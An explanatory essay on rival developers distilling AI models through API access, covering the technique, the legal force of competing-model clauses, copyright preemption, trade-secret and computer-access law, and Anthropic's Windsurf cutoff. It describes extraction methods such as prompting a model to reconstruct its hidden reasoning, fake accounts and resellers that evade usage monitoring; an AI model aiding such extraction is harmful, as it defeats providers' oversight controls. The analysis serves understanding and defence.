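# API access restrictions and terms of service as defenses against distillation by rival AI developers

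## How a rival can learn from a model it can only query

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own large models, often to get smaller ones that cost less to run. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their models over the internet, and a customer can save the answers and train on them. Both companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this and have put up contractual and technical barriers against it. How much those barriers achieve depends on two things that are hard to measure: how many months of progress a follower gains from distillation, and how many of those months the barriers prevent it from gaining.

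Business customers typically connect through an application programming interface (API), a paid channel through which their software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Developers report the size of distillation campaigns in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay on the provider's computers, so a rival can learn only from the text that the model returns.

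### Probabilities and text

The word had a narrower meaning when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They were working at Google on networks that classify images and speech. Such a network gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information too. A picture of a BMW has a small chance of passing for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of passing for a carrot. A student that sees those two numbers learns something about likeness that the bare label "BMW" leaves out. To bring such small numbers into play, the three researchers computed the probabilities as

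$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, and $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution, so that unlikely labels weigh more, and the student trains to match the whole flattened distribution. On a test of handwritten digits the large teacher made 67 errors, while a smaller network made 146 with ordinary training. The smaller network made only 74 once it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. Another student never saw a 3 during its training and still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, after the researchers corrected its built-in bias against that digit.

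A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before picking one. API customers generally receive only the chosen tokens. For this reason, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, concludes that distillation in the technical sense "is not actually possible" through an API. A rival could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up, but the estimate would be rough and each sample would require a paid request.

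So rivals train on the text. The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a model on example requests and answers. If $x$ is the request and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability the student gives to each token the teacher generated, given everything before it. The sum doesn't include the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. Hinton and colleagues argued that full probabilities carry much more information per example, so a student can often learn from much less data. A rival without them has to collect more exchanges to compensate, and each one costs money and leaves an entry in the provider's records.

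### What a rival does with the answers

The simplest method is to train a student model to imitate the teacher's answers. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how little this could cost. The Stanford group started from 175 human-written tasks with answers and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 similar instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on eight chips for three hours, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the student won 90 times and its teacher 89. However, the judges were five of the people who built Alpaca, and the requests were for things like drafting emails. Alpaca was also more prone than its teacher to inventing facts. The result is good evidence that a cheaply trained student can imitate its teacher's style on everyday requests, but weak evidence about hard ones.

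For hard problems, a rival would rather have a model's reasoning than just its answer. A reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a rival can use it as a worked solution to train its own model. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, roughly tripled a small model's score on a mathematics test by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model. American providers often hide their models' traces from customers, so rivals try to get them indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts that the company traced to DeepSeek showed Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that first produced the response, but it may still be good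 training material.

A rival can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. If the task is a sum or a program, a simple check can show whether the attempt succeeded. An essay or a piece of legal advice needs a judge, so the rival can send the student's attempt to the teacher with a rubric (a list of criteria and points) and use the score as the reward. The student then learns from its own attempts, and the teacher may supply only the score. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's requests included this kind of rubric-based grading. Interconnects doubts that the scores were used in a live training run, given how widely DeepSeek had spread its access, and interprets the requests as an experiment.

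Much of the remaining use is preparing training data. Reinforcement learning requires large numbers of tasks, and Anthropic describes rivals who had Claude generate tens of thousands of them. Others have a teacher model rewrite, filter or translate material they already hold. In one project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. That gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and company documents, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Interconnects calls most distillation "rather benign", referring to this sort of data processing. Individual requests of this kind also look much like those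 of an ordinary business customer.

### One coding task, from request to training example

Suppose a rival wants its model to get better at repairing software. An engineer takes an open-source calendar program that fails on 29 February and an automatic test that exposes the fault. A script sends the code and the error message to the teacher through the API, with a prompt to repair the program and write out the reasoning. The teacher returns a request for a second file, which the script supplies, and then a request to run the test again. Each round trip is one exchange, so a difficult bug may take dozens. Interconnects guesses that exchanges in the coding campaigns Anthropic has disclosed used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each.

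The last reply contains an explanation and a few changed lines. The script puts the lines into the program and runs the test. If the test fails, the script discards the reply or queries the teacher again. Code suits distillation well because the rival can check much of the teacher's work automatically and keep only what passes. A cleaning step then removes duplicates and any sentence in which the teacher names itself. This cleaning may not always work. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, although a model could also learn that from the many chatbot answers on the public web.

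Each remaining request is saved to a file with its accepted reply. During supervised fine-tuning, the student trains on the reply token by token, following the formula above, along with many thousands of pairs from other programs. It learns little from any one pair. The broken calendar and its test are useful even without the teacher's reply, because together they form a reinforcement-learning task that the student can attempt by itself. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Straits Times, that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The rival also keeps the file if the provider closes its account, so access restrictions affect only the exchanges it has yet to make.

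### What the answers cannot supply

A student model has to be fairly capable before it is trained on a teacher's outputs. Taori and colleagues named two needs, a strong pretrained model and good examples, and the teacher supplied only the examples. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. A small team can skip it by starting from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that wants to come close to the best American models needs a correspondingly strong base model and the chips to train it, or at least to run it.

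Reinforcement learning sets a second limit. It makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely, so the attempts have to come from the model being trained. A teacher's attempts don't include the student's characteristic mistakes. Interconnects points out that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's outputs cannot replace them.

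Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argued in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that reinforcement learning is increasingly what keeps a developer ahead, and that "distillation allows you to extract those capabilities." Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The two positions can be reconciled. A student that imitates a model trained with reinforcement learning starts from a higher point, but it still has to spend computing resources on its own attempts if it wants to go further. How many months distillation saves a rival depends largely on how much of the gain survives imitation, which is still unknown.

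More data from a better teacher does not always help. Researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, and Interconnects describes choosing and mixing such data as a research problem in its own right. Distilled models also tend to stay behind the leading ones. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap and that it would be difficult to truly surpass the leaders, according to a paraphrase in Hindustan Times. However, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of the larger Opus line, and Interconnects attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic had unrestricted use of Opus, which a rival limited to API access does not have.

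### How the dispute arose

Few people object to distillation itself; the dispute is over authorization. Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" but restricts the training of competing systems without its permission, as The Straits Times reports. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using outputs to build competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". Chinese developers are not the only ones who use the technique. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with other firms' models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The accusers' position on authorization is weakened by the accusations they face of having trained on other people's work without permission, which Computer Weekly's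 *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes.

These rules predate the dispute with China. By March 2023, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) contained a competing-model clause, a contract term that forbids customers to use a model's outputs to develop models that compete with the provider's. The same paragraph required customers to stay within OpenAI's usage limits, limited them to supported countries and barred them from trading API keys without consent. The Stanford group cited the clause as one reason for keeping Alpaca non-commercial. Academics and builders of open models in the United States worried about such clauses through 2022 and 2023. According to Interconnects, the worry faded during 2024, and no provider had acted against a smaller developer.

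In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that could compete with ChatGPT at what looked like a fraction of the cost. Within days, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation. In a statement in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), it said more cautiously that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and that Microsoft believed the accounts were affiliated with DeepSeek. OpenAI published no proof, as Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted at the time.

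In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, but little new evidence has become public. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and its sister model V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so the list cannot describe how DeepSeek made the original R1, though it may refer to later versions.

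By then, AI developers were routinely disclosing suspected distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling its models, using "new, obfuscated methods", the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, and in September it attributed another 151 million to Alibaba, according to ThePrint.

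Six kinds of restriction now stand between a rival and the teacher's answers:

- Competing-model clauses make it a breach of contract to develop a competing model with the outputs.
- A provider can revoke the access of a particular company that it regards as a rival.
- Anthropic refuses to sell to customers in China and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere else.
- Usage limits, identity checks and monitoring hold down what one account can collect and help to expose accounts that work together.
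- Providers can hide a model's reasoning trace, or alter its answers, so that the text is worth less as training data.
- The US government can add penalties of its own, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table", as The Straits Times reports.

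## Contract terms against training competing models, and whether courts would enforce them

The competing-model clause is the oldest of these restrictions and the easiest to adopt. Providers have used it mainly as a ground for closing accounts. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, and they doubt that one would win. Their doubts apply most strongly when a service is open to anyone, and less when the defendant is a business that signed up, paid and lied about who it was, as Anthropic says the distillers did.

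### What the clauses forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the OpenAI agreement quoted above apply to businesses that use their APIs. In 2024, Henderson and Lemley collected other developers' clauses, including Google's and Microsoft's.

| Provider | What a customer may not do | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Competing models, with an exception |
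| Anthropic | Use its access "to build a competing product or service"; training a rival model counts as one example | Competing products of any kind, including attempts |
| Google (Gemini, 2024) | Use the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" | Competing models |
| Microsoft (Copilot, 2024) | Use the services or their data to "create, train or improve" any other AI service | All other AI services, competing or not |

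These differences would matter in a lawsuit. OpenAI would have to show that a customer used its answers to develop a model. Anthropic's clause concerns the purpose of access, so a customer that signs up to build a rival model is in breach even if it never trains one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold their business customers responsible for other people's actions. OpenAI's customers must not let their own users break the restrictions, and they are liable for affiliates that use the service, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in contracts. Anthropic's customers may not help a third party do what the clause forbids or resell the service without approval. The resale ban is absent from an earlier version of Anthropic's terms. Companies that use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, accept the same Anthropic clause on competing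 products.

Customers can still train some models on the outputs. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits training tools for sentiment analysis, summarization, information extraction, semantic search and a few similar tasks. It prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation. An older copy of OpenAI's terms had a comparable exception for models that classify or organize data, as long as the customer did not distribute the models to third parties. It also allowed customers to use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

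Anthropic's help page also prohibits using outputs "as training targets for models", which seems to conflict with the tools it permits. If a company has Claude label 50,000 reviews as positive or negative and then trains a small classifier to reproduce the labels, it is using outputs as training targets. Presumably Anthropic means this prohibition for models that compete with its own, but its terms don't define "competing", and the word covers more customers each time Anthropic launches a product. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Anthropic tries to exclude that rule with a term that treats neither side as the drafter.

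Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and asked developers to put "Llama" in the names of models they derived from it.

A provider benefits most from terms it can enforce without going to court. Anthropic can suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating the restrictions, which takes far less evidence than proving a breach to a judge or an arbitrator. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. It can also ask for information to verify who the customer is, and it can end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice.

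### A claim for breach, step by step

Suppose a Chinese developer opens API accounts with Anthropic in the name of a software company in another country, collects several million exchanges, and trains a chatbot on them. Anthropic finds out and wants compensation.

Anthropic would first have to show that there was a contract. Its terms take effect when a customer accepts them electronically or first uses the service, whichever comes earlier. Most American courts will enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, a standard that Henderson and Lemley consider very low. Anthropic should meet that standard, since users must accept the terms when they create a Claude account. It would be harder to link the developer to an account in another company's name.

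A plaintiff would then have to prove that the developer broke the clause. Anthropic's records show what each account asked and what Claude answered, but not what the account holder did with the answers. A chatbot that introduces itself as Claude is weak evidence, for the reason given earlier. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts asking Claude to write out its reasoning can be stronger evidence, because they suggest an intention to train a model, which may be enough under Anthropic's wording. OpenAI would probably need the developer's training data as well. Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, so a court order to produce it might achieve little.

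Anthropic would then have to show what the breach cost it. The developer also trained on its own data and perhaps on the answers of other companies' models, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of the chatbot's quality came from Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, so it can't easily claim to have lost sales there. It would have to show that customers elsewhere chose the Chinese model and would otherwise have paid for Claude.

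Even if Anthropic could prove all this, its own terms bar both sides from recovering lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the developer had spent $3 million on exchanges, it would owe at most another $3 million, doubling the price of its training data. That is still cheap if the data saved it months of work.

Anthropic might avoid the cap by suing for fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach. A developer that lied about its identity to obtain the service could face such a claim. OpenAI's contract seems to allow broader damages claims. In an unofficial copy of the business terms, the exclusion of indirect damages does not protect a customer who has broken the restrictions.

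Because money is such a weak remedy, a provider may prefer an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Anthropic's terms send disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco for most customers, but allow either side to seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions. A court could order the developer to stop using Claude, delete the exchanges and withdraw the chatbot. Withdrawing the chatbot would achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights, its trained parameters. In 2023, for example, Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

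Finally, Anthropic would have to collect any damages it won. An arbitration award is more useful for this than a court judgment because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty that requires national courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions, including public policy. Chinese courts have only occasionally recognised American judgments, and they are unlikely to enforce an American injunction against a leading Chinese AI company. Enforcement is easier against a developer with subsidiaries or bank accounts in the United States, but the named customer in this example is the software company, which may own almost nothing.

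### Buyers who never accepted the terms

The claim is even weaker if the developer never deals with the provider. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen buys 400,000 coding exchanges with Claude from a transfer station, a reseller that passes requests to a US model through its own accounts and hides who the real user is. The firm trains on the exchanges without ever seeing Anthropic's terms.

The reseller is clearly in breach. It resold the service without approval and, if it knew what the exchanges were for, helped a third party train a competing model. OpenAI could also rely on its ban on buying, selling or transferring API keys. But winning against the reseller would do little to stop the firm. Damages would be capped at the fees the reseller paid, and the firm would still have the exchanges and could use another reseller.

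A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so Anthropic has no ordinary breach claim against the firm. Henderson and Lemley regard this as a basic limit of the clauses compared with copyright, which can be enforced against anyone. Anthropic's best chance would be to show that the reseller acted as the firm's agent, in which case the reseller's acceptance might bind the firm too. Agency is more plausible if the firm sent its own requests through the reseller than if it bought a finished dataset. Anthropic could also allege that the firm knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract, but it would need evidence of what the firm knew, and copyright law may block this claim as well.

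Rivals can obtain some outputs without anyone breaching a contract. Providers generally don't forbid customers to share outputs, and researchers have published large collections of them, including one with a million ChatGPT conversations. A company can train on such a collection without having agreed to the provider's terms.

### Does copyright law override the clause?

Copyright could be enforced against third parties who never accepted the provider's terms, but it probably doesn't cover model outputs, because American law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office applied that rule to AI-generated material in 2023, a federal court did the same in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. OpenAI also assigns whatever rights it has in the output to the customer, and Anthropic does the same on condition that the customer complies with its terms. Anthropic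 could argue that a distiller broke the terms and so never received the rights, but those rights probably don't exist. Henderson and Lemley think model weights are mostly uncopyrightable too, because an automated process produces them and they serve a purely functional purpose, though this matters less here because API customers never receive the weights.

Their main argument is that the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, such terms. Congress decided which works deserve protection, and the Act preempts state law, including contract law, when it creates equivalent rights. If a company could post terms online that forbid people to reuse uncopyrightable text, it would be giving itself a private copyright that Congress refused to grant.

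American courts have two tests for whether federal copyright law preempts a state-law claim. Under express preemption, set out in Section 301 of the Copyright Act, a judge asks whether the material is the kind copyright deals with, and whether the claim amounts to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. A claim survives this test if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. Under conflict preemption, which is broader, the judge asks whether enforcing the state law would stand in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

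*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the best precedent for the providers. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings cheaply to consumers under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and offered the listings online for less. The listings were facts that anyone could copy, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that "a simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to a copyright, because it restricts only the parties, whereas a copyright restricts everyone. Many courts have followed the decision. A provider would argue that customers who train competing models on its outputs have done what Zeidenberg did, because they obtained uncopyrightable material by accepting a condition and then broke it to compete.

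The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has ruled the other way. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim merely duplicated a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. The two are less alike than that, because Google displayed the same text to the same kind of reader, while a distilled model usually writes new text. A provider could argue that it objects to the building of a rival product, not to the copying itself. But a developer has to copy the answers to train on them, and a judge in New York might see little difference.

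*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is the strongest case for preemption. Bright Data collected public posts from X, the social network, and sold them. X sued for breach of its terms, among other things. Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, dismissed the claims on the ground of conflict preemption and gave three reasons:

- X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it was trying to exclude others as an owner would.
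- Its terms would have stopped people from making fair use of the posts, the limited unlicensed use that copyright law permits.
- X would have gained control over material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and counts of likes.

Henderson and Lemley believe that a competing-model clause fails on all of these grounds. Providers disclaim ownership of the outputs but still control their use. Their clauses contain no exception for fair use, the defence the same companies rely on when copyright owners sue them. The outputs are also mostly free of copyright.

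But the ruling fits API customers less well than it fits Bright Data. Alsup was concerned with information "open to all" and with standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of users. He expressly excluded contracts that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. That exception covers a company that negotiates an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, while one that clicks through the standard API terms is somewhere between that case and X's users. Claude's answers also don't exist until a customer asks and pays for them, so restricting their use takes nothing out of the public domain. Courts have been more willing to enforce contracts that include a promise to pay, but the competing-model clause is a separate promise, and Alsup counted X's wish to charge for its data against X.

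A provider could also object that preemption applies only to the kind of material copyright covers, and that machine-written text falls outside it because the Copyright Office requires a human author. No court has decided the point. Henderson and Lemley reply that facts have no human author either, yet courts have held that copyright law preempts claims over facts in a literary work. Their reading seems better, because otherwise contracts could give the most protection to the material with the weakest claim to it.

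The law in California matters most for Anthropic, because its terms specify California law and courts for most customers. The question is open there. In 2017 the legal scholar Guy Rub counted the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, among those that follow *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley now list it as "perhaps" among those that don't. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. Arbitrators would hear most claims for damages, and their decisions set no precedent.

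The most instructive case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, though it is better known for its ruling on computer-access law. hiQ collected data from LinkedIn profiles for its analytics business, and its contractors used fake accounts to do so. In 2022 the district court in San Francisco found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. hiQ's conduct was close to what providers allege against distillers, so the ruling suggests that a Californian court might well enforce the clause against a direct customer. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms could hold up where the user actually agreed to them. Their scepticism is better justified for third parties and for the size of any award.

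### Trade secrets and deception

Trade-secret law has the advantage that copyright law does not preempt it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, but it expressly treats reverse engineering as proper. A distiller would argue that it studied a product by using it, as a carmaker might take apart a competitor's engine. Henderson and Lemley add that a standard-form contract banning reverse engineering might be preempted.

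The statute also lists "misrepresentation" as an improper means, which helps a provider whose customer used false identities. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered defendants who had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website open to anyone. No single quote was secret, but the court held that taking so many could amount to taking the secret database behind them. It later upheld the finding of misappropriation. A distillation campaign with millions of exchanges looks similar, although a student model only approximates the teacher's behaviour, while the quotes in *Compulife* were exact copies of the database's contents.

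A provider would also have to identify its secret. The model's answers are a poor candidate. Anthropic's terms define a customer's outputs as the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic could hardly claim them as its own secret. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate. OpenAI has threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal them, which is some evidence that it treats them as secret. But if a rival only got the model to reconstruct its reasoning, the provider would have to show that the reconstruction disclosed what it had hidden.

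### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorization or "exceed authorized access". For years many courts applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that misusing information he could lawfully access did not violate the Act. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to web pages that require no login, and upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles.

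Like Van Buren, an ordinary API customer who secretly trains a rival model had permission to use the system, and breaking a promise about how to use the answers isn't hacking. The customer's position changes once the provider closes its account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A rival that returns under a false name after such a letter would have trouble claiming permission. Revoking a named company's access may therefore help a later lawsuit more than the clause against training rival models does.

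Other legal claims are less promising. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled that trespass to property requires damage to the computers themselves, and paid requests don't damage a server. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but most outputs have no copyright. Claims for unfair competition or unjust enrichment tend to face the same preemption defence as contract claims.

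### Competition law as a limit on the clause

A defendant could also argue that the clause is illegal because it suppresses competition. Companies are generally free to refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious of a company that agrees to deal only if the other side doesn't compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a federal judge in California let customers pursue a claim that LinkedIn gave better API access to businesses that agreed not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley consider competing-model clauses anticompetitive on their face and the least likely of all AI terms to survive.

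An antitrust challenge to a clause against training competing models may fail, because it usually requires proof that the clause harms competition in a market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other, and developers can also train on the outputs of open-weight models with permissive licences. If all the leading providers impose similar clauses, a developer sued for breach could argue that the combined effect shuts out newcomers, but it would need evidence that newcomers can't do without the restricted outputs. A ban on training direct substitutes is also easier to defend than a broader one, such as Microsoft's ban on improving any other AI service.

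California's Business and Professions Code, Section 16600, voids contracts that restrain people from engaging in a lawful business, and is best known for voiding employees' non-compete agreements. For contracts between businesses, the state Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should weigh a restraint's benefits against its harm to competition. Anthropic's help page offers two justifications that a judge could consider: the provider shouldn't have to subsidise its direct competitors, and models trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures. The safety argument is weaker than it looks, because the clause prohibits models based on whether they compete, regardless of whether they are safe.

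### European law

Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and disputes go to arbitration in Dublin. OpenAI's European consumer terms contain the same ban on competing models, as ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* records. EU law has no close equivalent of American copyright preemption, and one leading case, *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), supports contractual restrictions. It concerned a price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website despite terms that prohibited it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive doesn't stop a database's owner from restricting its use by contract if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in databases protects it.

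Model outputs probably have neither copyright nor database right protection in the EU. The database right rewards investment in gathering existing data, and the EU Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating new data doesn't count. A clause against training competing models may therefore be enforceable in Europe, subject to national contract law and EU competition law, even though the same lack of protection threatens it in the United States. It would still bind only those who agreed to it.

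### The providers' own training data

Several lawsuits accuse providers of training on other people's work. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell accuse Anthropic of using tens of thousands of songs without permission, as Business Standard's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement* reports. Anthropic disputes their allegations. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley want nearly $50 million from the company, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. Anthropic had earlier agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after a judge found that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

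This history would not excuse a customer who broke a contract. Under a defence called unclean hands, American courts can refuse to help a party that has itself behaved badly, especially one seeking an injunction, but the bad behaviour generally has to be connected with the dispute. How Anthropic obtained novels has little to do with whether a customer lied to get API access.

A provider's claim that its own training on public text is fair use could still influence the case through preemption, because the provider would have to explain why its customers should give up a similar argument by contract. According to Business Standard, the book litigation raised a distinction between training on copyrighted material and acquiring it illegally. OpenAI and Anthropic can draw on that distinction and answer that they, too, object to how distillers obtained the outputs, through false accounts and resellers.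 That answer invites questions about the pirated books, and it works better for a fraud claim than for the competing-model clause, which applies equally to a customer who was honest about everything except its plans.

Henderson and Lemley suspect that this conflict of interest makes providers reluctant to sue. Losing may make a provider's own clause worthless, while winning would strengthen the position of websites whose terms forbid scraping. Some of those websites are already suing. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for breach of its user agreement, among other claims. Henderson and Lemley point to Google, which had not sued the AI companies that reportedly scraped YouTube against its terms, although it could easily afford to.

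No AI developer was publicly known to have sued over distillation by early October 2026, so no court has ruled on whether a competing-model clause is enforceable. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) confirmed in July that there was no lawsuit between Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Anthropic had publicly accused OpenAI of violating its terms a year earlier. A claim could be in private arbitration without outsiders knowing. In June 2026, Anthropic used a letter to the Senate's banking committee to accuse Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities.

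## Revoking the access of a named rival

A provider that identifies a customer as a competitor can close the account. It disables the keys that the customer's software sends with each request, so later requests return an error. It can also restrict access by selling less capacity, withholding new models or allowing only certain uses. The provider doesn't have to prove that the customer trained on its models' outputs, so it can revoke access for ordinary commercial reasons as easily as to prevent distillation. Of the three best-known cases, only the most recent involved a customer whose owner had admitted to distillation, and the provider never carried out that cutoff.

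### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' AI models. In spring 2025, news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling Windsurf for its Claude 3.x models. It gave less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought it. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still an independent company.

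Anthropic first said it cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", according to the news roundup *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan then confirmed that the main reason was the reports of OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

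The OpenAI deal collapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and senior researchers. On 14 July, Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Cognition's chief executive told staff that Windsurf now had "full" access to the latest Claude models (Wu, *Cognition's acquisition of Windsurf*, 2025). The cutoff had lasted about six weeks.

Anthropic could have had good reason to worry about distillation. A coding tool passes its users' requests to the model and can save the answers, and Wu said Windsurf had hundreds of thousands of daily users. If 200,000 of them each sent Claude 20 requests a day, that would be 4 million exchanges a day. Four days would produce 16 million, the number Anthropic later attributed to three Chinese companies. Privacy settings would have kept some of those exchanges from OpenAI, but it would also have seen which suggestions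 programmers accepted.

However, Kaplan's explanation was about selling to a competitor, and Anthropic didn't accuse Windsurf of breaking its terms. Anthropic also restored access as soon as OpenAI was no longer set to buy Windsurf, even though Windsurf had released its own coding models and Cognition kept developing them. The evidence suggests that Anthropic cut off access mainly for commercial leverage against OpenAI, and perhaps partly as a precaution about data.

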